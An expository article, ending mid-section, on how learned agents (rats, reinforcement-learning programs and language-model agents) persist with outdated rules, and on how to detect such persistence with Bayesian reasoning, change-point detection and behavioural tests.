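# Outdated and mistaken policies in learned agents: how to detect, explain and correct them

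## What a learned policy is and how it goes out of date

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them in pursuit of a goal, and uses the results to choose what to do next. Animals, people and some computer programs are agents. An agent's policy is the mapping from situations to actions that it follows. Agents learn their policies mostly from experience, which reflects how things used to be. When its surroundings change, an agent may keep following a rule that once worked but no longer helps it reach its goal. Such a rule is called a *stale policy*. An agent can also learn a *mistaken policy*, a rule that never worked reliably, from a coincidence or a hasty generalisation.

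### A lever that used to deliver food

A rat in a box gets a food pellet when it presses a lever. The rat is the agent and the pellet is the reward. Nobody shows the rat what to do, which is how reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, where the learner gets the correct answer for every example. Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* that in reinforcement learning an action either brings reward or doesn't, and the agent has to explore the alternatives to find out which actions do.

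The *value* of pressing is the reward the agent expects from it. After each press, the agent moves the value a fraction of the way towards the reward it got. That fraction is the *learning rate*. If a pellet counts as 1, the value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first pellet raises the value to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.19, and after thirty pellets it is about 0.96. The policy can then be simple: the agent does whatever has the highest value, and occasionally tries something else.

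Suppose someone disconnects the lever, and the box also has a chain that yields a pellet on three pulls in ten, for which the rat has already learned a value of 0.3. The first empty press lowers the lever's value from 0.96 to 0.86. The policy keeps favouring the lever until the twelfth empty press, when the lever's value falls below the chain's. With a learning rate of 0.5, two empty presses would be enough, but the rat would also abandon a working lever that jammed twice in a row. Any learner that averages over its experience will show some persistence, so twelve wasted presses don't prove a defect. But if someone switches learning off while the lever's value is 0.96, the policy will favour the lever permanently. Programs that people train first and put to use afterwards are often in this position.

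The rat as described is a *model-free* learner. It stores a value for each action but does not record why that value is high. If the rat eats until it is full, the stored value of pressing is still 0.96, because the value changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result. This kind of learning takes little computation when the rat chooses an action.

A *model-based* learner stores what leads to what (pressing brings a pellet, pulling the chain sometimes does) and works out the value of each action when it has to choose. If the pellets lose their value, its next choice can reflect that without it having to press again. This takes more computation, and the model can itself be out of date. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) summarises an early form of the idea, from a 1948 account by the psychologist Edward Tolman. Tolman thought that animals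 build maps of their environment. A narrow, strip-like map holds one path from the animal to the goal, while a comprehensive map also covers the ground around it. Both produce the same behaviour until something in the environment changes, and then only the animal with the comprehensive map finds another way. Good performance under the old conditions therefore cannot show which kind of learner an agent is.

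Large learning systems use a neural network instead of a table of values. The network's connection strengths, or *weights*, determine how it turns an observation into action values or action probabilities, and training adjusts these weights.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it does not run programs or retain information from earlier sessions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model together with a *harness*, the software that surrounds it. The harness determines what the model observes, what goes into its input, which actions it may take, where the state of the work is stored and how results are checked. It also runs the loop that connects these parts.

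When a user asks such an agent to fix a bug, the harness assembles the *context*, which is the text the model receives. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model produces a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the context and calls the model again, and this repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. The weights usually stay fixed during the session, so the agent learns new information only through the context. Some harnesses also keep a *stored memory*, a set of files or a database that outlasts the session.

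So a rule of action can be in the weights, the current context or stored memory, and each requires a different method to change the rule.

When a software library renames a function, a model trained on years of code with the old name may keep writing the old name. That tendency is in the model's weights, and to change it there, developers have to retrain or edit the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that both risk side effects on other abilities. Such a rule is also hard to inspect, because the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of parameters.

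A rule in the context is much easier to change. If an agent has called the same search tool twenty times today and it worked each time, that record is part of the input for the twenty-first choice. One error message or one sentence from the user may be enough to change that choice. But the correction lasts only as long as the context does, and in the next session the agent starts from its weights again. Position in the context also matters. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that models retrieve information less accurately when it is in the middle of a long input.

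A policy can therefore change while the weights stay fixed, and this holds outside language models as well. Botvinick and colleagues describe work from 2018 in which researchers trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries information forward in time, on a series of related choice tasks with different reward probabilities. The trained networks could adapt to new tasks of the same kind without any change to their weights. Slow learning in the weights had produced a second, faster kind of learning in the networks' activity. This result does not establish whether the faster learning would cope with a kind of change absent from training.

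Stored memory takes the most steps to update. Suppose an agent has saved a note to publish releases with a certain script, and the team then replaces the script. Something has to write a new note, mark the old one as superseded, and make sure that the right one is retrieved when needed. The last step is harder than it sounds because memory systems commonly retrieve notes by their relevance to the question, which doesn't show whether they are still valid. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agent memory, notes that a stale entry can remain highly relevant. A question about publishing a release could therefore still retrieve the old note.

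Even an agent that retrieves the new information may fail to act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which later evidence overturns something an agent has stored about a user. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. Agents can also form bad rules from good experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote their experience into general lessons and made the lessons too broad. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems it had used to build its memory.

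Anyone repairing a policy has to know which of these places contains the fault. Deleting a bad note doesn't remove the same rule from the weights, and a correction typed into the current session doesn't change the note.

### When persistence is an error

From the outside, several different conditions look like an agent stuck in its ways. Imagine a coding agent whose tests keep going wrong.

- **Stale policy.** The project switched to a new test command last month. The agent still runs the old one, which now tests nothing.
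- **Mistaken policy.** The agent once reran a failing test, which passed by luck, and has since rerun failing tests until they pass. This never was a way to fix anything.
- **Changed goal.** On Monday the user asked for fast code and on Tuesday for readable code. The agent leaves a slow function alone. Somebody who knows only Monday's request will think that it is ignoring the timing results.
- **Lack of skill.** The bug needs a kind of reasoning that the model cannot do. A fresh copy of the agent, with no history to be stuck in, fails in the same way.

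The remedies have little in common, which is the practical reason for keeping these cases apart. Four conditions do most of the sorting. Persistence with an old rule is an error when:

1. the agent's goal is unchanged;
2. the old rule now fails to serve that goal;
3. evidence of the failure is available to the agent;
4. a better action is within its reach.

The first condition is harder to apply than it looks, because one can state a goal at several levels. A full rat that keeps pressing is doing well if its goal is to get pellets, but the pressing is pointless if its goal is to satisfy hunger. The tester should choose the level before running the test. Another problem is that a trained system may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal during training.

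The third condition excuses the first failure after any unannounced change, since no agent can respond to a change before there is some sign of it. It may excuse many more failures when the change is *silent*, with no announcement and no error message. An agent whose tool keeps reporting success has little evidence of the change, unless it could have checked the result itself. Comparing the agent with a fresh one helps test the fourth condition. If agents without the history find the better action and the experienced agent does not, the history is probably the cause.

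### Water jars and card sorting

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiments on the subject in 1942. He called the phenomenon *Einstellung*, German for a mental set. Subjects had to measure out an amount of water with three unmarked jars. In a typical problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). In the sequence Shulman describes, subjects first solved six problems of this type, then two "critical" problems that could be solved by the same method or a much shorter one. The ninth problem, called the extinction problem, had only a short solution, and two more critical problems followed.

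*Mind the Trap*, a later study of mindfulness and rigidity, lists examples of each type. When jars A, B and C hold 23, 49 and 3 and the target is 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling A and pouring off C (23 − 3). When the jars hold 14, 39 and 8 and the target is 6, the long method gives 9, and only A − C gives the right amount.

One group of college freshmen used the long method in 77% of their solutions to the first two critical problems. Luchins concluded that habit had blinded his subjects. He and Edith Luchins later tried to prevent the effect, in one variation by using real jars and water, but had little success. In an abstract that Psychology Software Tools reproduces, they describe a state in which a habit controls the person who has it.

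By the four conditions, the 77% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the old rule still works on a critical problem. It takes a few more pours, but Shulman objected that a practised subject could finish the long method in seconds and would probably need longer to stop and find the short one. Sticking with the old rule may therefore have been sensible. The extinction problem is a better test because the old rule gives a wrong answer there and the right one is easy to find.

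Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, repeated the experiment with 81 undergraduates and varied the amount of practice. Luchins had said that practice beyond the first problem made no difference.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both early critical problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
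| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

In the group that had ten practice problems, nobody took the shortcut both times when the long method still worked, but everybody dropped the long method when it failed. A sizeable share of people failed the extinction problem, which the long method couldn't solve, only after twenty or forty practice problems. The practice groups had only about a dozen people each. Crooks and McNeil also scored the extinction problem only as right or wrong, so some of the failures after forty problems could be due to fatigue rather than the long method. Still, the results for students with no practice show that the problem itself was well within reach.

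The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which David Grant and Esta Berg introduced in 1948, makes it clear whether the old rule still works. Nyhus and Barceló (2009) describe the standard procedure in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment of prefrontal executive functions*. The subject matches up to 128 cards, one at a time, to four key cards. The cards show figures that differ in colour, form and number. The examiner does not reveal the sorting rule and only tells the subject whether each match is correct. After ten correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, for example from colour to form. The test continues until the subject has completed six rules or sorted all the cards.

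A subject who keeps sorting by colour after the examiner has rejected it makes a *perseverative error*. All four conditions hold, because the aim is still to sort correctly, colour no longer works, the examiner's feedback clearly shows this, and the alternatives are printed on the card. The first wrong match after the switch is not a perseverative error, since the subject could not have known that the rule had changed. The number of errors does not show whether a subject missed the change or noticed it but could not stop using the old rule.

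*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card test to language-model agents. It replaces the cards with groups of interchangeable tools and changes which group works without telling the agent. Ye counts a return to the previously reliable tools as perseveration only if the agent had settled on them before the change, because an agent that was still trying out tools has no old rule to persist in. The card test builds in this requirement by changing the rule only after ten correct matches.

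## Deciding when failures show that a rule has stopped working

In the card-sorting test, the examiner never misreports a match, so the subject can trust a single "wrong". Most feedback is less reliable. For example, a search tool that works nine times in ten will sometimes fail when nothing has changed. We can call an agent's persistence an error only if we know how much persistence the evidence justified.

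### When it pays to keep going

People can give up too early and hold on too long in the same task. In *When to quit*, Tsypes, McGuire and Dombrovski (2026) had 277 adults choose repeatedly between a small immediate reward and a larger one that came after 1, 2, 3 or 20 seconds, with each delay equally likely. Most of the participants had depression, some had attempted suicide, and 68 were healthy controls. The best plan is to wait three seconds and then give up, because the larger reward arrives by then on three trials in four and otherwise takes another 17 seconds. Participants were not told the delays, so they had to learn this. Among the controls, about 60% of the decisions to stop waiting came after the three-second mark.

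Yet participants in every group were also more likely to refuse to wait at all on the trial right after an unrewarded one. In this task that was a mistake, because the delays on successive trials were independent, and a failure is a reason to change behavior only if it helps predict what comes next.

Many goals bring no reward until they are complete, so abandoning one partway means losing the progress made. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) gave 30 people a game in which they filled nets with one kind of seafood. Only full nets earned a reward, and switching to another kind meant emptying the net. The quantities on offer drifted from trial to trial and occasionally jumped. The players stuck with their current catch for longer than a model that simulated future offers and picked the quickest way to a full net, and the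 difference grew as the net filled up. They also attended less and less to good offers elsewhere, while remaining comparatively sensitive to a collapse in the offer they were following.

In a second experiment, five patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, persisted less than patients with damage elsewhere and filled their nets faster. Excess commitment therefore slowed players down in this game. Holton and colleagues suspect that it is useful outside the laboratory, where reconsidering takes effort and ignoring distractions helps people to finish things, but their experiments did not test this.

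In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed the penalty for leaving. Players collected sets of seven tokens and kept any partial set when they switched to another kind of token. One kind was the easiest to get for 30 rounds, and then a different kind was. Players still favoured the set on which they had made the most progress, even when a planner that estimated the time to completion would have chosen another. Telling players how far apart the odds were, without saying which kind had the better odds, helped, but the bias remained.

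In the model that fitted the players best, a goal's value is the progress so far multiplied by the current rate of progress. Aenugu and O'Doherty call this product *momentum*. It requires no planning, and it fades slowly when progress stops. In their simulations, momentum did almost as well as planning when the odds changed gradually, but fell behind when they reversed suddenly. So in one environment the same persistence can be a sensible approximation that takes little computation, and in another it can cause errors.

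Switching also takes time and mental effort, as Aenugu (2027) notes in the thesis *Building agency*, which argues that staying with a task can be the best way to build small skills that are useful again later. Ignoring the alternatives for a while doesn't always hurt, either. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, some people's choices looked more like they were comparing the current option with a threshold than comparing all the options with each other. How much a person did this had no measurable relation to how well they performed.

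### How many losses justify a switch

In simple cases, we can calculate exactly how long an agent should persist. Suppose an agent chooses between two options, A and B. The better one wins on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and they swap places between trials with probability 0.1. The agent knows these probabilities and is certain that A was better on the last trial, so it chooses A again. This time it loses.

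Before it saw the outcome, the agent had to give B a probability of 0.1 of being better, because of the possible swap. A loss on A has probability 0.8 if B is now better and 0.2 if A still is. Bayes' rule gives the new belief that B is better:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The options may swap again before the next trial, which moves the belief to 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35. A is still the better bet, with a 59% chance of winning against 41% for B. If the agent chooses A and loses again, the same calculation gives

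0.35 × 0.8 / (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2) ≈ 0.68

After allowing for one more possible swap, the belief is 0.64. B now has the 59% chance, so the agent should switch. It has no reason to try B earlier just to gather information, because exactly one of the two options is good and a result on A is equally informative about both.

The two losses have to come close together. A win after the first loss lowers the belief that B is better to 0.12, and another loss then raises it only to 0.49, just too low for the agent to switch. The assumption that the agent starts out certain matters less. If it starts from a long run of wins instead, the two losses raise the belief to 0.37 and then 0.72, so the agent still switches after two losses. A long run of wins can't make it much slower to switch, because the possible swap keeps it from starting any trial more than 90% sure of A.

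Whether failures show that a rule has stopped working depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how often the better and worse options swap. In this table, the worse option always wins as often as the better one loses.

| Better option wins | Swap probability per trial | Losses in a row before switching |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 4 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 1 |
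| 70% | 0.10 | 3 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 4 |

One loss is enough whenever the swap probability is higher than the good option's failure rate, because a swap is then the more likely explanation. A single loss is therefore enough in a task where the good option is always rewarded and the bad one never is. Mice in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* faced reward probabilities of 80% and 20% with a swap probability of 0.02, so an ideal mouse would leave after the third loss. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* describes an ideal observer for a task with reward probabilities of 70% and 10% and a swap probability of 0.05, where three losses are also needed.

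*Impulsivity Relates to Multi-Trial Choice Strategy in Probabilistic Reversal Learning* explains that an agent that works this way infers a hidden state, namely which option is currently correct. Unlike the rat with its stored values, it does not learn a separate value for each option. *Retrospective Inference as a Form of Bounded Rationality* treats the task as a hidden Markov model with two parameters, the probability of a reversal and the reliability of the feedback. An agent can reason correctly from a wrong value of either parameter. If it assumes a reversal probability of 0.01 when the true one is 0.1, it will switch after four losses instead of two, even though it has no difficulty letting go of old rules.

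It is possible to estimate what an agent assumes. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* had people predict which of two sources would produce the next tone, and fitted the swap probability (the *hazard rate*) separately for each person. The fit uses the calculation above in logarithmic form:

new log-odds = old log-odds, adjusted for a possible swap + log-likelihood ratio of the new evidence

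The adjustment moves the old belief towards even odds, and moves it further when swaps are frequent. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* found that people in two tasks also gave old evidence less weight when the environment changed more often. A tester who reports that an agent, human or artificial, kept following the old rule for two trials too many should therefore say what the agent could have known about the rate of change.

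The example ignores the drawbacks of switching. After two losses on A, an agent that switches to B for good can expect to gain 0.17 of a win on the next trial. This advantage shrinks by a fifth with each later trial, because further swaps make the current belief less relevant. The gains add up to about 0.86 of a win. If the drawbacks of switching outweigh that total, perhaps because a team would have to rewrite its scripts for another tool, the agent does better to stay with A and wait for more evidence.

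### Raising an alarm while the agent is at work

Somebody who looks after a working agent seldom knows the swap probability. They have a stream of outcomes and want an alarm soon after the success rate drops. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the update as

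W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ℓ(n))

where ℓ(n) is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the latest outcome after the change, divided by its probability before the change.

Suppose a tool call normally succeeds with probability 0.9, and we want to detect a fall to 0.5. Each failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the total, and each success adds ln(0.5/0.9) = -0.59. Let the threshold be 4. If the calls go failure, success, failure, failure, the total runs 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24, and the alarm goes off at the fourth call. Because the total never drops below zero, a thousand past successes can't offset new failures, whereas they would in a plain average of all past outcomes.

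After the change, successes and failures are equally common, and the total rises by an average of (1.61 − 0.59)/2 = 0.51 per call, so it reaches the threshold of 4 after roughly eight calls. This average rise is also the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two outcome distributions, a measure of how easy it is to distinguish them from data. Xie and colleagues show that the delay is approximately the threshold divided by this divergence. If the success rate falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, the divergence is 0.044 and the delay is about 90 calls.

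A lower threshold raises the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. With the threshold at 4, a healthy tool that succeeds nine times in ten causes a false alarm about once in 320 calls. At 2, the alarm goes off whenever two failures have no more than two successes between them. That cuts the average delay to a little over four calls, but a healthy tool now causes a false alarm every 47 calls. Above 4, each extra unit of threshold adds about two calls of delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. The right setting depends on how much harm a false alarm does. One every 47 calls may be acceptable if it triggers a quick check, but it is hardly acceptable if it makes the agent discard everything it has learned.

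These figures assume that outcomes are independent, but an agent's outcomes often aren't. Ten failed retries during one network outage are closer to one failure than to ten. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that each interaction with a deployed model depends on earlier ones, so a monitor may have to look for a change in outcomes given the preceding history. Xie leaves open what to monitor, but possible scores include user corrections, the consistency of retrieved documents and the error rate for one group of users. An alarm might lead to recalibration, a fallback system, human review or the suspension of one feature.

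Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM alarms on language-model agents, most of them built on small open models. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's text features, token uncertainty and tool use, then accumulates its prediction errors. It caught between 48% and 100% of the runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the set-up. But a monitor calibrated on Qwen 2.5 and moved to Llama 3.1 raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, it ranked them well. A team that replaces the model in its harness therefore has to recalibrate the monitor, or it will mistake the new model's normal behaviour for a fault.

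Basic CUSUM also needs a guess at the success rate after the change. *Bayesian online change-point detection*, which Adams and MacKay (2007) introduced in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, can work without one. It tracks the probability of every possible *run length*, the time since the last change. As *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero with each new outcome. For each candidate run length, the method predicts the next outcome from the data since the supposed change, then raises or lowers that run length's probability according to how accurate the prediction was.

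Suppose a tool has succeeded on 18 of 20 calls and then fails three times. One explanation is that its success rate has not changed. Another is that the rate changed to an unknown value just before the first of these failures. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the three failures are about 50 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first. If changes happen about once in a hundred calls, the odds are still two to one against a change. A fourth failure raises the factor to about 170, which makes a change more likely than not. The full method also weighs every other point at which the rate could have changed.

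The Bayesian method outputs a probability, which helps when different responses need different degrees of confidence. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) cites this as an advantage of Bayesian methods, and adds that likelihood-ratio tests such as CUSUM can raise a false alarm over a single outlier. However, the Bayesian method requires a prior assumption about how often changes occur, which mattered so much in the two-option example.

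### Forgetting and starting afresh

An agent can also adapt without deciding that something has changed. A *sliding window* uses only the most recent outcomes, say the last 20. If the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then ten calls later half the window still dates from before the change, and the estimate is around 0.7. A window of five would by then contain only outcomes from after the change, but its estimates are twice as noisy. *Discounting* keeps all the data and gives old outcomes steadily less weight. The rat's learning rate of 0.1 is a form of discounting in which an outcome loses half its weight after about seven more outcomes. With both methods, the agent forgets at a rate chosen in advance, whether or not anything has changed.

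A *restart* discards what the agent has learned and begins again, either on a schedule or when a detector raises an alarm. This suits an abrupt change that affects everything. If only one of 30 tools has changed, a full restart also discards good knowledge of the other 29.

Alarm-driven restarts are appealing because they need no advance knowledge of how often the environment changes. But a detector with strong theoretical guarantees can still be useless in practice. MASTER, previously the leading method of this type for reinforcement learning, looks for changes indirectly, by checking whether the agent's losses exceed what theory allows in an unchanging environment. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) calculated that MASTER would need more than 10^19 episodes before its detector could trigger. They also found an error in the proof behind its guarantees and see no way to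 repair it.

Their own method, DARLING, tests the environment directly. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode, in which the agent acts at random and the results go only to the detector. The detector keeps separate records of the rewards and of what each action leads to, and a shift in any of them restarts the learner. Gerogiannis and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with an agent that always follows the best policy of the moment. Apart from logarithmic factors, DARLING's regret grows in proportion to

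√(S × A × H³ × N × T)

for S situations, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes. Four times as many changes thus double the loss. They also proved that no method can do better than this rate in the worst case. The guarantee for DARLING holds only if the changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the situations where they occur. In their experiments it beat every rival they tried, including on gradual drift, for which they had not designed it.

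Probing is necessary because a competent agent stops trying the options it considers inferior. Suppose the chain in the rat's box begins to deliver two pellets on every pull, making it a better choice than the lever, which still works. A rat that spends all day at the lever will not find out, however good its change detector is, because it gets no data about the chain.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in *bandits*, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Its method alternates between trying each of a small set of informative actions and letting the ordinary learner choose for a while. The detector splits each monitored record into "before" and "after" at every possible point, and restarts the learner if the two averages differ too much at any split.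 This method outperformed the existing ones in nine kinds of bandit problem, and did better still when it learned which actions were worth probing instead of taking them in turn.

Small changes remain a problem for all these methods, whose guarantees generally assume that every change is large enough to detect in reasonable time. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) drops that assumption and studies how missed changes affect a learner that relies on restarts. After a missed change, such a learner keeps mixing old data with new, so its estimates may be wrong for both periods.

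### Failures that look like successes

All these calculations start from a list of successes and failures, and that list can be wrong. Suppose a tool for saving records begins to lose them but still returns "accepted" every time. CUSUM counts each call as a success, subtracts 0.59 and stays at zero for as long as the fault lasts. The Bayesian method assigns more and more probability to a long, healthy run, and a restart method never restarts. The messages have the same distribution before and after the change, so the divergence between the two distributions is zero and no choice of threshold can reveal the fault.

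Detection also slows when only some failures produce an error message. If the true success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.5 but only a quarter of the new failures produce an error message, the apparent rate drops only to 0.8. The expected detection delay then rises from about eight calls to about 90, even with a detector tuned to the smaller drop.

Dubey's behavioural monitors showed this limit in practice. Of 30 runs without artificial faults, seven ended silently with the job undone. The monitors missed all seven, while a five-line check that the last step contained an actual answer caught them all. In another comparison, Dubey recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results and checked that the agent had made every required call. These two checks caught 96% of the failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy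 runs. A tool result that is wrong but plausible passes both checks, because the recalculation uses the same wrong number. Catching that error requires comparing the result with a source outside the run.

The choice of outcome signal therefore comes before the choice of algorithm. For the tool that loses records, reading back what it stored and counting the failures will reveal the fault, but even the best detector will miss it if its only input is the word "accepted".

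## Testing a reinforcement-learned agent for outdated rules

A monitor has to wait for something to go wrong, but a tester can change the agent's environment on purpose, and so knows when the change happened and what the right response is. Psychologists developed most of these tests on rats, but the tests also suit programs that learn by reinforcement. Programs are easier to test in one respect, because the tester can save a copy of the trained agent and start every test from that copy, so that no test affects the next.

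The agent must have mastered the original task, or there is no old rule to test. Each test then changes only one feature of the task. Devaluation, which makes an outcome less valuable, comes first because it doesn't change which actions lead to that outcome, so a failure has fewer possible explanations.

| Test | What the tester changes | What stays the same | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation | The food loses its value | What pressing leads to | An identical agent whose food keeps its value |
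| Contingency degradation | Food comes just as often without a press | The food's value | An agent that gets as much food, but only by pressing |
| Omission | Food comes only if the agent does not press | The food's value | An agent that gets food at the same moments, whatever it does |
| Reversal | The better and worse options swap | The options and the size of the rewards | An agent with no reversal, and a new agent that knows only the new arrangement |
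| Changed route | The usual path closes | The start, the goal and its reward | Trials with the path open, and a check that the agent knows other paths |

### Devaluation in numbers

Suppose that pressing a lever leads to food worth 10, and that pulling a chain is worth 2. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has learned that Q(press) = 10, where Q is the usual symbol for the stored value of an action. The tester then makes the food worthless, for instance by feeding the agent until it is full, while the lever is out of reach. The agent hasn't pressed, so Q(press) is still 10 when the lever comes back. After n presses that bring nothing of value, it is

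10 × 0.9ⁿ

This gives 2.06 after 15 presses and 1.85 after 16. The agent therefore needs 16 presses before the chain looks better.

A model-based learner stores that pressing the lever leads to food and that the food is now worth 0, so it pulls the chain as soon as the lever comes back.

The figure of 16 depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5 the model-free learner needs three presses, and at 1 it needs one, so a fast model-free learner can look flexible to a tester who only counts presses. The first choice after the devaluation is the most informative. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) stress in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that the two types of learner differ in kind on such tests, not only in speed.

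The tester gives no food while counting presses, because if each press delivered the worthless food, the model-free learner would learn directly that pressing is no longer worthwhile, and the test would measure how fast it learns. Without food, the devalued agent and the comparison agent get the same feedback. Both will press less over time, but any difference between them must come from what they knew beforehand. Two model-free learners would behave identically, each stopping after 16 presses. Of two model-based learners, the devalued one would never press the lever, while the other would start by pressing it.

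When the agent is a program, the tester can also switch off learning during the measurement, which prevents the gradual decline. This may not be enough for recurrent networks, which can adapt through their activity while their weights stay fixed, so withholding the food is still useful when testing them.

The tester also needs to offer the food by itself, because an agent that still takes it may not have learned that the food is worthless. If the agent refuses the food but keeps pressing for it, the pressing is a habit. The test does not show whether a stored value or repetition alone sustains the habit.

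The tester can also add a reward where there was none. In the latent learning experiments that Tolman reviewed, rats first explored a maze without food. Once food appeared, they quickly did almost as well as rats that had found food there from the start. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cautions that rapid improvement may only reflect fast learning from the new reward. To rule that out, the tester needs a comparison agent that has not explored the maze. The usual design for programs also has a separate reward-free phase, so the learning system is given a signal of when the change happens that an agent at work would not get. *Latent learning* (2025) describes a version in which an agent learns to find 15 of the 20 objects in a maze and then has to find the other five, which it has only passed on the way.

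### Changing what an action leads to

In contingency degradation, the old action still earns the same reward, which makes the change easy to miss. Suppose a press takes effort worth 1 point and brings food worth 10 points half the time, for a net value of 4. Doing nothing brings nothing. The tester then starts delivering food half the time when the agent does not press as well. Pressing is still worth 4, but doing nothing is now worth 5. A model-free learner that rarely pauses is unlikely to discover this, and its stored value for pressing gives it no reason to stop. If pressing took no effort, both choices would be worth 5 and continuing to press would not be an error. Free food may also make an animal less hungry, so the comparison agent should get the same amount.

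An omission test makes pressing harmful, because the agent now loses food each time it presses. In the devaluation example, a model-free learner would again need 16 unrewarded presses before the lever's value fell below the chain's. If an agent with a known learning rate presses far more often than that, its stored value can't fully explain the pressing. The comparison agent gets food at the same moments, regardless of its own behaviour. If the two agents press equally often, the agent in the omission test has not learned that pressing makes it lose food.

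In a reversal test, the agent experiences the new outcomes directly, so both model-free and model-based learners can adapt, and a slow reversal doesn't show which kind the agent is. The tester can still measure how long the agent persists and compare that with the number of losses that would justify a switch. Comparing the agent with a new one helps show whether the old rule caused the delay. Ye's test with groups of interchangeable tools applies the same idea to language-model agents.

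How well an agent adapts to a reversal can depend on what the tester reverses. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares Disco, a learning algorithm found by automated search, with algorithms designed by people. When the agents' observations were reversed, Disco reached a final normalised score of 0.99, while A2C, a standard model-free algorithm, reached only 0.33. When the sign of the reward was flipped instead, both scored close to 1. In the video game Breakout, Disco scored 9.8 points before the actions were reversed and 8.8 at the end. A2C and PPO, another standard algorithm, finished at 5.2 and 5.3. A weaker player would finish lower even without a reversal, so to show that A2C and PPO persisted with their old rules, the tester has to compare each agent's final score with its own earlier score and with its score in a run where nothing changed.

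The changed-route test goes back to experiments in which Tolman and Honzik let rats learn three paths to food and then blocked the shortest. Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, gave people a version of the test on a four-by-seven grid with hidden obstacles and penalties. In the first experiment, all 19 people whose data they analysed had learned to plan the best route. An "accident" closed that route on about a third of the later test trials. From the point where players had to turn back, the shorter remaining route was worth an average of 38.8 points and the longer one 48, so someone who simply took the next-shortest route would choose wrongly.

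Participants were generally able to revise their plans when a route closed. Fakhari and colleagues fitted 12 models of learning and planning to choices made while all the routes were open, then used them to predict the choices after a closure. A model-based learner predicted those choices best. But the task was easier than one with an unannounced change, because participants were told that accidents might happen. Failing this kind of test also doesn't prove that an agent is following an outdated rule, since it may never have learned the other routes. The tester can check this by starting the agent partway along one of them.

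### Storing where an action leads, but not what it is worth

Some learners adapt to certain changes but not to others. One example is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe it as a table M of expected future visits. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent expects to visit state s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The agent stores the reward R(s′) of each state separately and combines the two when it needs a value:

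V(s) = sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

The agent can use the same table to value individual actions. Suppose the left corridor of a maze leads to a red box worth 10, and the right corridor leads to a blue box worth 2. Without the discount for later visits, going left gives one expected visit to the red box, and going right gives one expected visit to the blue box. The agent therefore values going left at 1 × 10 = 10 and going right at 1 × 2 = 2.

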